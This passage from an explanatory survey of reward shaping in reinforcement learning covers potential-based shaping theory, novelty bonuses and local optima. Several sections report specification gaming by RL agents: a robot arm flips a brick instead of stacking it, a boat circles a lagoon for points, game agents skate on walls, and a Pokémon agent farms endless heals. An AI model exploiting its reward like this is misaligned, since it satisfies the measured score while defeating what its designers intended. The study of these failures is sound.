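| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Moving the held brick toward the second one | Rises from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

While designing these rewards, the researchers saw an agent flip the brick over instead of lifting it, because they had based the grasping reward on the height of the wrong point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the brick. Flipping the brick raises that face by the brick's full height and is far easier than stacking it on another brick. A fuller definition of success would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other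 brick. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers easily miss one of these conditions.

In another failure, the agent grasped the brick correctly but did not stack it, because letting go would end the reward for holding the brick before the reward for stacking began. Suppose 40 steps remain. Holding on earns 40 × 0.25 = 10. Letting go and settling the brick into place takes, say, 8 steps without reward. A successful stack then earns 1 for each of the remaining 32 steps. If a failed attempt earns nothing, the agent should try only if it succeeds more than 10/32, or about 31%, of the time. The wolf had the same problem. The finished policy should stack every time, but an agent that is still learning to stack loses reward by practising.

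A third agent learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but made the brick impossible to stack. Fixing any one of these problems would not have prevented the others. When Popov and colleagues rewarded only reaching, grasping and stacking, the agents quickly learned to grasp and then made no further progress. The agents solved the whole task only with the complete set of rewards, which gave steadily more reward as the agent carried the brick toward its destination. The final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials, but the researchers warned that a small mistake in a shaping reward can make learning fail completely.

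### Novelty bonuses and the noisy television

Some designers avoid picking subgoals and reward the agent for finding anything new. They call this an intrinsic reward, because the agent's own experience determines it rather than the task. In a common version, a second network tries to predict what the agent will see next, and the agent earns more when the prediction is worse:

F = −log₂(probability the network gave to what happened)

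The agent earns a large reward on its first visit to a corridor. As the network learns what the corridor looks like, the probability it assigns to the next view approaches 1 and the reward falls to zero, so the agent moves on. But if a television switches to one of 32 channels at random, even a perfect network can assign each channel a probability of only 1/32. Every press of the remote control therefore earns the agent −log₂(1/32) = 5, however long the network trains.

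Burda and colleagues built this situation in a simulated maze with nine rooms. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, the agent never found it. With a curiosity bonus added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The bonus now distracted the agent and learning slowed drastically, although some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

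The same researchers let two curious agents play Pong against each other, with no reward for winning points. The rallies grew so long that the game software broke down and began cycling its colours at random. This was harmless in an experiment on pure curiosity, but a designer who wanted an agent to win would have to make the reward for winning a point greater than the value of prolonging an interesting rally.

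The noisy-television problem can also arise from a game's ordinary scenery. Forbes and colleagues mention an earlier Pokémon agent, by the programmer Peter Whidden, whose novelty reward ran into a version of it because parts of the scenery are naturally noisy. They add that another popular novelty bonus is less prone to the problem but can make agents noticeably risk-seeking once they have made the easy discoveries.

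Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still call the problem open. They tested seven exploration bonuses in Mountain Car, a simple task in which a car moves in a valley, and measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited. They then added an action that froze the car and displayed random numbers. Coverage fell for every method:

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Fall |
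|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (their own method) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
| Ensemble (disagreement among several predictors) | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| EDT (distance from earlier states) | 82.2% | 53.5% | 35% |
| RND (error in predicting a random network) | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38% |
| AMA (prediction error minus estimated noise) | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |
| EME (another distance-based measure) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 64% |
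| IDF (prediction error for things the agent controls) | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |

Their method rewards the improvement in the network's predictions instead of the size of its errors. Random numbers produce almost no reward because the network never gets better at predicting them. This addresses the cause of the agent's attraction to noise, but four of the six other methods explored more when there was no noise. The method's lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each method had only five runs and the results varied widely between them. Designers can make noise less attractive to the agent, but doing so may reduce exploration.

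### Small rewards that outweigh large ones

When a reward has several terms, how much each adds to the total depends on both its size and how often the agent can collect it. The video game company Ubisoft learned this with Roller Champions, a team sport on roller skates. To score, a team must carry the ball past a series of checkpoints and then throw it through a goal. Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, wanted agents that were fun to play with, and they added a reward for skating on the walls with the ball. This reward was at most 0.003 at a time, while each point scored was worth 2, so an agent would need to collect the largest wall reward 667 times to match one point.

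The agents nevertheless stopped trying to score and skated on the walls. The wall reward was tiny, but the agents received it immediately, step after step, whereas scoring a point required a long sequence of actions against opponents who were trying to take the ball. A reward for passing failed in the same way. Iskander and colleagues concluded that rewarding behaviour not directly related to winning "did not work". When they removed both rewards, the agents learned to pass and skate on the walls anyway, because doing so helped them win.

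The team did influence strategy another way, by changing how much a side lost when its opponents earned a reward. When a side lost the full amount, the agents became cautious and defensive, and never tried for goals worth several points. With half the amount, they balanced attack and defence. With no penalty, they quickly learned to score goals worth several points but took longer to learn to defend well. Scoring remained the main source of reward in all three versions, so an agent couldn't do well by ignoring the game.

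### Pokémon Red

Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, show several of these mechanisms at work in one agent. They trained it on roughly the first fifth of the game, which includes beating Brock, the first major opponent, and crossing a cave called Mt. Moon to reach Cerulean City. The reward had four terms:

| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Event | 2 for each important battle, conversation or step in the story |
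| Navigation | 0.005 for each new place visited in the episode |
| Healing | 2.5 × the share of its full health that each Pokémon regains |
| Level | 0.5 for each level the team gains, falling to 0.125 once its levels total 22 |

Each term rewards something a good player does, and the level term even includes a limit to discourage endless training. The researchers then changed one term at a time, and also changed the Pokémon with which the agent began. These are averages over five training runs:

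| Starting Pokémon and reward | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Heals per episode | Places visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle, all four terms | 99% | 85% | 13 | 4,275 |
| Squirtle, navigation × 10 | 4% | 0% | 0 | 3,284 |
| Squirtle, no navigation | 0% | 0% | 0 | 35 |
| Squirtle, no level term | 95% | 79% | 12 | 4,560 |
| Squirtle, no healing term | 99% | 91% | 1 | 5,637 |
| Charmander, all four terms | 69% | 53% | 26 | 2,871 |
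| Charmander, no healing term | 94% | 88% | 3 | 5,399 |
| Bulbasaur, all four terms | 95% | 0% | 399 | 2,283 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing term | 97% | 26% | 9 | 4,787 |

The healing term has the same flaw as the bicycle's reward, since the agent is rewarded for regaining health but isn't penalized for losing it. If a Pokémon loses a quarter of its health and gets it back, the agent earns 2.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Four rounds of this earn 2.5, more than an important battle. Bulbasaur and the wild bats in Mt. Moon, called Zubats, both have moves that drain health from an opponent. An agent with a Bulbasaur learned to fight Zubats in nearly endless battles, with each side draining the other. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center for one more heal. The agent averaged 399 heals per episode and never reached Cerulean City.

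The healing reward's effect ranged from helpful to disastrous depending on the agent's starting Pokémon. With Squirtle, the agent mostly did not exploit this loophole. A designer who had tested only Squirtle would have had little reason to suspect the healing reward, which even seemed useful. Without it, the share of agents that beat Misty, the second major opponent, fell from 27% to 7%. Pleines and colleagues explain that agents without the reward stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, so after a defeat they had to walk back from the start. In at least one of the five Charmander runs, however, the agent fought wild Pokémon near its home town and went back to the player's mother to be healed.

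The navigation reward shows how narrow the range of workable weights can be. Without it, the agent barely left home. At the normal weight, an event is worth as much as 400 new places. At ten times that weight, an event is worth only 40, and the agent began to avoid battles and menus because they used up steps it could spend walking. Only 4% of the agents trained this way beat Brock. Much of the map can be reached only after beating him, so these agents also visited fewer places than agents trained with the normal weight.

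The carefully designed level term seems to have been unnecessary. Without it, the agent's strongest Pokémon still reached about the same level, 27.5 on average. Winning battles raises a Pokémon's level anyway, and the event term already rewarded many of those battles. The agent also completed slightly more of the seven milestones the researchers tracked (4.6 against 4.2), but the runs varied so much that this difference may be chance.

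When the agent could choose its first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Charmander was one step closer, and discounting made saving that step worth more to the agent than an easier fight later. With a discount factor of 0.997, waiting one more step for an event reward of 2 reduces its value by about 0.006. Brock is more than 3,000 steps away, so the entire reward of 2 for beating him is worth only 2 × 0.997³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0002, when the agent makes its choice.

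Pleines and colleagues warn that adding reward terms to fix such problems may create new ones. Their agent would need another reward to get past a tree that blocks the way to the third major opponent, and that reward would have to fit with the other four.

### CoastRunners and the wrong task reward

The most famous example in this field, often described as a shaping failure, began with a different mistake. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% higher than human players.

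By OpenAI's own account, its researchers added no bonus to the game's score. They used the score as the whole reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race, but the game gives no direct reward for progress round the course. The score was therefore the agent's task reward, and it was a bad proxy for finishing. Krakovna and colleagues instead call the points for hitting targets a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That description is understandable, since the game's designers may well have used the targets to lead human players along the route.

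The two errors need different repairs. The bicycle's designers had a correct task reward, for reaching the goal, and spoiled it by adding a bonus for driving toward the goal. They could have removed the bonus, or made the agent lose as much for driving away as it gained for driving toward the goal. In CoastRunners the error was in the task reward itself, so even a potential-based bonus would have left circling in the lagoon as the best policy. The researchers needed a different task reward, such as one for finishing quickly. Both errors can occur together, as with the Lego brick, where the grasping bonus was an addition to the task reward and also measured grasping badly.

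The two errors produce the same behaviour because the learning algorithm receives only one number at each step, with no record of whether someone added the points as a hint or mistook them for the goal. In both cases, a better learner can give the designer a worse result. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. A weaker agent might never have learned to time its turns in the lagoon, and might have finished the race instead.

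## Which shaping rewards leave the best strategy unchanged?

The shuttling agent made a profit because each step toward the goal earned a bonus, while stepping back cost nothing extra. In 1999, Ng and colleagues described a form of shaping reward that closes this loophole. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. At each step the agent earns the change in potential, with the new state's score discounted by one step:

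F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A policy is optimal under the combined reward r + F exactly when it is optimal under the task reward r. The potential usually estimates how close a state is to success, but the theorem holds even if the estimate is bad. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established this equivalence in 1975. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works can't safely add any other kind of shaping reward.

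### Why the rewards cancel

Consider an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, the shaping rewards contribute:

| Step | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| s₁ to s₂ | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| s₂ to s₃ | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

The γΦ(s₁) in the top row cancels the −γΦ(s₁) below it, and the two γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the general version for a path of T steps:

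total shaping = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks toward zero. With γ = 0.99, a potential of 100 adds only about 0.004 after 1,000 steps. Only −Φ(first state) remains, and the agent can't influence it because it doesn't choose where it starts.

The cancellation happens on every path, so it also holds for the average over chance events. If V(s) is the expected return of some policy from state s, its expected return under the combined reward is

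V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Every policy's value from s shifts by the same amount, so a policy that beats another by 3 under the task reward still beats it by 3 with the shaping added. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore also stay near-optimal, which matters because agents rarely find the exact optimum.

For the shuttling agent, let Φ be −3 times the number of steps to the goal, with γ = 1. A step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2, and a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. Together they earn −2, the same as without shaping. Walking the 10 steps to the goal earns 120, as it did with the faulty bonus, but now every detour lowers the total.

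The γ in the formula is easy to overlook, and its effects can look like a bug. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still in a state with a potential of −10 receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step. But if it stands there forever, the discounted total is 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, and any other policy that starts from that state also receives 10 in shaping. If the designer tries to fix this by using the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent receives (1 − γ)Φ(s′) more per step than under the original formula. Next to a goal, where the potential is 10, that adds 0.1 for every step spent waiting.

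### What can go wrong at the end of an episode

Most training tasks do end, and then the term γᵀΦ(last state) doesn't fade away. The agent's choices determine where it finishes, so this term can change which policy is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings, both one step away from a state whose potential is 0:

| Ending | Task reward | Potential | Combined reward if γ = 0.99 | Combined reward after the repair |
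|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 0 | 1,000 | 990 | 0 |
| Right goal | 100 | 10 | 109.9 | 100 |

The agent should choose the goal worth 100, but the shaping makes the worthless one look nine times better. The shaping favors the worthless goal for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends fixes this. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without ending there.

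Grześ had earlier proposed a different rule, which gives no shaping reward for the last step. That doesn't work, because the states just before the two goals could have the misleading potentials. The agent would then collect its 990 one step earlier, and the last step would not subtract it.

A time limit also ends an episode, so the rule applies there too. Suppose the agent on the line is halfway to the goal when time runs out. It has earned 15 in shaping so far, and it earns another 15 when its potential jumps from −15 to 0. An agent that never moved would receive all 30 at the last moment, which would look like a reward for failure in the training log. The shaping still gives the agent no reason to stand still, because an agent that reaches the goal also collects 30 in shaping, plus 90 from the task.

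With γ = 1, the potentials of the states that end an episode needn't be zero as long as they are all equal, because shaping then adds the same constant to every policy's return. With γ below 1, even equal potentials can change the best policy. If γ = 0.99, a final potential of 50 adds about 45 to the return of an agent that finishes in 10 steps and about 18 to that of one that finishes in 100. This gives the agent a reason to end the episode early, and crashing may be the quickest way to do that.

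### In what sense the form is necessary

Many shaping rewards that aren't potential-based are still harmless in a particular task. If going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing, a bonus of 0.5 for going right doesn't change the best choice, but it would if going left earned only 0.3. The potential-based form is necessary in the sense that any other shaping reward makes a wrong policy optimal for some combination of environment and task reward.

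A rough version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose two paths lead out of the same state, and the shaping rewards along them add up to 2 on one and 0 on the other. Now choose a task reward that gives 1 for the path without shaping and nothing for the other. The task favours the unshaped path by 1 to 0, but the combined reward favours the other by 2 to 1. A shaping reward that is safe for every task must therefore add up to the same total on all paths out of a given state. Call that total G(s). It consists of the reward for the next step plus the discounted total from there on:

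G(s) = F + γG(s′), so F = G(s) − γG(s′)

This is the potential-based form, with Φ = −G.

The argument works only if the agent can choose between the two paths. The 1999 proof guaranteed this choice by assuming that the designer knows nothing about which states can follow which, so any state might lead directly to any other. Designers usually know more than that. For example, someone building a grid world may not know where the walls are but can rule out jumps across the map. Jenner and colleagues proved that the potential-based form is still necessary under a much weaker condition. Wherever two different states could come next, there must be two different actions that might lead to them. If chance alone decides between the two states, a larger reward for one of them need not change what the agent should do.

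A designer who knows the environment completely can go beyond potential-based shaping without changing the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Using the additional changes requires detailed knowledge of the task, though, and engineers often turn to trial and error because they lack it.

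### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) offers a simpler way to think about the theorem. Many learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, each estimating the return the agent will get if it takes a certain action in a certain state and acts well afterwards. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate for that state and action part of the way toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state.

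Wiewiora compared a learner that receives potential-based shaping with one that receives only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for each state s. If both learners have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts throughout training.

Suppose a step earns no task reward and leads from a state with a potential of 2 to one with a potential of 3, with γ = 1. Each learner moves its estimate for the first state halfway to the new target. The shaped learner starts with every estimate at 0 and receives a shaping reward of 3 − 2 = 1, so its estimate rises from 0 to 0.5. The other learner receives no reward, but it starts with estimates of 2 for the first state and 3 for the second, so its estimate for the first state rises from 2 to 2.5 and stays 2 above the shaped learner's.

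That gap is the same for every action in the state, so it doesn't affect a learner that chooses actions by the differences between their values. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions work this way, including those that take the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Under these rules, the two learners behave identically. Wiewiora advises engineers who store values in a table to set the starting values and leave out the shaping rewards. Shaping may still be useful when there are too many states for a table, because writing a potential function can be easier than making a neural network start with chosen estimates.

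The guarantee is less surprising if a potential is seen as a first guess at the value of each state, which experience eventually corrects. Klassen's slides describe the ideal case, where the potential equals the true optimal value of each state. The best action in every state then has an expected combined reward of 0 and any worse action has less, so the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knew those values would not need to train an agent. Wiewiora warns that if the initial guesses are below the true values, an agent can take extremely long to reach a goal for the first time.

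### Potentials over actions, and potentials that change

A potential over states can express "it is good to be near the door" but not "turn the handle now". In another work from 2003, Wiewiora and two co-authors extended the method to potentials that depend on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

With this form, the agent has to add each action's potential back before comparing actions to recover the best policy. This is because the shaping lowers the value of each action by its own potential, and these potentials can differ. Suppose turning left is truly worth 5 and turning right 4, and the designer gives them potentials of 3 and 0. Under the combined reward, left is worth 2 and right is still worth 4, so without the correction the agent would wrongly choose right.

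Designers may also want to revise a potential during training, for instance when a program learns it from the agent's experience. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that this is safe if the algorithm uses the potential each state had when the agent arrived there. Otherwise the terms no longer cancel. Suppose an agent enters a state while its potential is 2, and the designer raises it to 5 before the agent leaves. If the algorithm adds 2 on arrival and subtracts 5 on departure, the agent loses 3 that no other step gives back.

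If the shaping reward is computed correctly, the potential never has to stop changing. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated their result with potentials that changed at random throughout training, although some researchers had thought that an agent couldn't converge until its shaping rewards did. They also showed that no choice of starting values can reproduce a changing potential, because those values are set before the changes happen. For a single agent, this difference affects how it explores but not which policies are optimal.

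### A flaw in a method for arbitrary advice

People often find it easier to say which actions they approve of than to score every state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method, dynamic potential-based advice, that was supposed to accept any such advice and still preserve the optimal policy. While the agent learns the task, the algorithm also learns a potential over states and actions, and adjusts it until

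γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = the expert's reward for the action

Once the potential has settled, the shaping reward equals the advice. This is a reason for suspicion, because unrestricted advice is what misled the bicycle-riding agent. The proposed safeguard involved the potential that an agent must add back when it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed this was the potential's starting value, and they set it to zero so that the agent would have nothing to add.

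Behboudian, Satsangi, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the agent has to add back the current potential, which by then has moved away from zero. They tested this in a two-by-two grid, where the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a bad "expert" gave it 1 for moving away from the goal. An agent trained with the 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, even with extra exploration. The problem hadn't appeared in the original experiments because they used only good advice.

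Adding back the current potential restored the best policy, but when the expert gave good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Under this method, repeated approval makes an action's potential more and more negative. Because the correction uses the latest potential, which is lower than those used in earlier shaping rewards, it discourages the agent from doing what the expert recommends.

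Behboudian and colleagues therefore took the advice out of the reward. Their agent learns the value of actions from the task reward alone and learns a separate value function from the advice. It adds the two when it chooses an action, with a weight on the advice that falls steadily to zero. The agent found the best route despite bad advice, and good advice sped up its learning in a larger grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

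Unlike the guarantee in the 1999 theorem, this one holds because the advice has no influence left by the time the policy is final. The designer chooses how long the advice lasts, and the experiments used the best setting for each kind of advice. In the small grid, bad advice faded over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't yet know whether the advice is good would have to guess.

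### Several agents

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko's proof also covers this case, showing that potential-based shaping neither adds nor removes equilibria.

Potential-based shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. When two robots meet in a corridor, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A higher potential on each robot's left could lead them to settle on keeping left. Devlin and Kudenko mention earlier experiments in which potential-based shaping made agents more likely to reach a better equilibrium. A badly chosen potential could presumably lead them to a worse one.

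The potential must also be zero at the end of a game with several agents. Grześ uses a two-step game in which both agents share the rewards. The first agent can choose a safe branch worth 9 or a risky one, where the agents earn 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 if they don't. No equilibrium includes a mismatch, because the first agent could switch to the safe branch. But if the mismatch has a potential of 100 that isn't reset to zero when the game ends, then with γ = 1 a mismatch earns −10 + 100 = 90, and deliberately failing to coordinate becomes a new equilibrium.

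### Making novelty bonuses repayable

The original theorem doesn't cover novelty bonuses, because they depend on everything the agent has seen and not just on its current state. Forbes and colleagues found a way to convert such bonuses into a form that leaves the best strategy unchanged, without writing a potential by hand. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the algorithm subtracts them all from its reward.

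With γ = 1, an agent that earns 5 for each of 100 presses of the television's remote control loses 500 at the end. If γ is below 1, the repayment has to grow like a debt with interest. For γ = 0.9, bonuses of 5, 3 and 1 on the first three steps require a deduction on the fourth of

5/0.9³ + 3/0.9² + 1/0.9 ≈ 11.7

This amount, discounted back to the start of the episode, equals the value of the bonuses. The total novelty reward for the episode is therefore zero under every policy, so watching the television can no longer be better than reaching the goal.

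Giving a reward and later taking it back is useful because of the delay. The agent learns about the bonus at once and about the deduction much later, so the bonus can still draw it into new areas early in training. Forbes and colleagues tested the approach in two small grid worlds, where it kept agents from settling on inferior policies and in some cases sped up training.

The proof applies only to bonuses that don't depend on what the agent does later. Most novelty bonuses meet this condition, but "empowerment" bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching states where it has more influence over the future, generally don't.

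Deducting all the bonuses on the last step can also mislead the agent for a while. It may learn that places it visits late in an episode are bad, even though designers often want it to explore those places. To reduce this effect, Forbes and colleagues subtract the average bonus from each bonus. They also describe a more general method that can spread the deductions over the episode, as long as it deducts each bonus exactly once and never before the agent has earned it. This could help in long episodes, where discounting makes the final deduction very large. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 22,900 at the end.

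### Why the guarantee can't impose a strategy

Suppose the courier's employer makes its charge potential-based by lowering the potential of the road past the school by 5. With γ = 1, a courier loses 5 on entering the road and gets 5 back on leaving it. Both routes start at the depot and end at the same address, so the shaping adds the same total to each, and the quicker route past the school is still the best.

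Potential-based shaping cannot change which strategy is best, so it is safe as a hint but useless when the designer wants a different strategy to be best. OpenAI's lane penalty and the penalties for motor torque in walking robots can work only because the agent never gets back the reward it loses. Their designers could not use the theorem to choose the weights. OpenAI's reward for changes in health is much closer to the potential-based form, because the reward for recovering health roughly cancels the penalty for losing it.

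There is a partial exception when two strategies tie for best under the task reward. Both remain optimal after shaping, so a potential can influence which one the agent finds first. But the shaped reward still favors neither, so the agent may drift to the other strategy later in training.

Even when the task reward favours the intended strategy, the theorem only compares policies and doesn't predict which one an agent will have learned by the time training stops. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) note that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but call the damage limited because the optimal policy stays the same. That helps only if training lasts long enough for the agent to find that policy. With a potential based on straight-line distance, a robot's best policy is still to walk around a wall between it and the goal. But if the way around first leads 20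 metres in the wrong direction, the robot loses about 20 in shaping reward before it regains any.

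## Why can an agent miss the intended strategy when the reward favours it?

An agent can improve only on behaviour it has tried, so, like the robot behind the wall, it may settle on a poor strategy even when a better one would earn more. And if two strategies earn the same reward throughout training, the agent may learn the one the designer didn't want. Both failures can happen even when the reward has no loop to exploit and no bonus that outranks the goal.

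### Dead ends with a good reward

Imagine a maze in which the goal is 5 metres from the start in a straight line. One passage runs 4 metres directly toward the goal and stops at a wall. Another runs 3 metres directly away from the goal, then bends round the wall and reaches it. The agent moves 1 metre per step. It earns 1 for each metre it gets closer, loses 1 for each metre it moves away, and receives 10 at the goal. With γ = 1, its attempts earn:

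| Where the attempt ends | Distance reward | Goal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dead end | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 metres along the other passage | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| At the goal | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The intended route earns nearly four times as much as the dead end. But an agent that tries the second passage and runs out of time after 3 metres does worse than usual, so the learning algorithm makes that choice less likely. The dead end is a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the return, although a large change would raise it. Suppose the agent takes its highest-valued action 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of four directions at random. Once it has learned to head for the dead end, it has a 2.5% chance of moving away from the goal at each step. It takes three such steps in a row about once in 64,000 tries.

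A potential-based version of this reward, with the potential reset to zero when time runs out, would stop the dead end from earning more than the other failures. But every failed attempt would then earn the same total, so the totals wouldn't show which one came closest to success.

In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, Singh and Makhabel (2026) encountered this problem with a two-legged robot 25 cm tall. They trained its navigation policy in a simulated maze whose three inner walls force the robot to weave from side to side. When the reward was based on straight-line distance to the goal, the robot walked toward the goal and pressed against the nearest wall. They then placed ten waypoints along the correct route and rewarded progress from each to the next. The new policy solved the maze in all of its final 100 evaluation episodes, but the researchers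 had to know the solution before they could write the reward.

A designer with a map can have a program work out the distances instead. *To the Max* (2024) compared a straight-line reward with one based on the true shortest path in two small mazes, and the shortest-path reward did better overall. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) tested agents that had to get from one end of a maze to the other. Straight-line distance to the goal was a good guide in a plain corridor, but in a large U-shaped maze nearly every other position scored worse than the dead end. The paper's method adds a reward for ending far from an "anti-goal", the place where a paired attempt ended, so two attempts can't both do well by finishing in the same dead end. It solved both kinds of maze.

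### Searching for novelty instead of progress

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, removed the reward for progress altogether. They call a problem deceptive when a reasonable search guided by the measure of progress is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. They studied this by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Evolution copies and varies the networks with the best scores, while reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single policy, but a misleading score can leave either one stuck.

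The researchers compared three ways of scoring a network. The first rewarded it for finishing close to the goal. The second, novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded it for finishing far, on average, from the nearest points where earlier robots had finished. The third gave random scores. Each run tested up to 250,000 networks.

| Maze | Closeness to goal | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
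| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

Novelty search took about 18,300 tests on average to solve the medium maze, while rewarding closeness to the goal took about 56,300. In the hard maze, the robot has to pass through areas much farther from the goal to reach it, and rewarding closeness worked no better than scoring at random. Novelty search escapes dead ends because the score for finishing in one falls as more robots finish there.

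The last row shows how much novelty search depended on the walls. With two of them gone, a robot could wander into the empty space outside and keep finishing in new places without learning anything about the maze. That space had much the same effect as the noisy television. The researchers also measured novelty by finishing position, which is what determines success in a maze. Measuring another aspect of behaviour, such as the number of turns, might have worked much less well.

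*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the comparison on harder mazes, and novelty search kept its advantage in enclosed ones. In the most deceptive maze, rewarding closeness to the goal never produced a solution in 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48 of them. A related method, which rewards behaviour that differs from a prediction based on earlier behaviour, succeeded in 67.

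Agents can stop exploring too early even without a misleading distance reward. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes this in language models trained to carry out long research tasks. The model's choices became much less random while its reward was still below the level it could eventually reach. Over a long task, even a small drop in randomness at each step compounds. If a better strategy takes five unusual choices, and the probability of each falls from 10% to 5%, the whole sequence becomes 32 times rarer. The researchers resumed training from a version of the model saved before the drop, with a stronger bonus for varied choices and a lower learning rate. Reward then rose to a new plateau. They did not apply the stronger bonus from the start because early in training it can stop the model from building on its first successes.

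### When the real goal is a poor reward to train on

It seems natural to reward an agent for exactly what the designer wants. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a limited agent may achieve more of the designer's goal if it trains on something else. They separate the reward r, from which the agent learns, from a score F, by which the designer judges the agent's whole lifetime. The optimal reward is then

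r* = the reward r that gives the highest expected F when the agent learns from r

The designer's own goal is one of the candidates for r, so the best candidate does at least as well as that goal and may do better.

In one of their experiments, an agent looks for worms in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, but the agent can't see it from any other square. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. F is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The researchers averaged the results over 200 simulated lifetimes:

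| Reward for eating | Reward for actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0 (random movement) | 0 | 60.5 |
| 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for worms ate about one in its lifetime. It planned as though its current observation contained everything relevant, so it had no record of which corridors it had just checked and kept expecting food where it had found some before. The best combination adds a second reward of 0.989 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. An action it last took ten steps ago earns about 0.89, six times the reward for a worm. This bonus sends the agent round the corridors in turn, and it eats the worms it finds there, even though the bonus looks as if it would distract the agent from its goal.

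A potential-based reward could not have done this, because the optimal policy for an agent with this faulty picture of the world gets stuck. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about agents with short lives. In another experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps. The best reward also encouraged opening boxes, so the agent had learned how to reach and open them by the time the food arrived. A bonus that wore off too soon would have been useless. Under some other rewards, agents kept the boxes open even more of the time but spent too little time eating.

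How much such a reward helps depends on the agent's weakness. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the agent see the worm from anywhere but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. The worm was never more than eight steps away, so an agent that could plan eight steps ahead did as well with a reward for worms alone as with any other. An agent that couldn't plan at all moved at random, so no reward helped it. For agents in between, the reward for actions not taken recently helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead.

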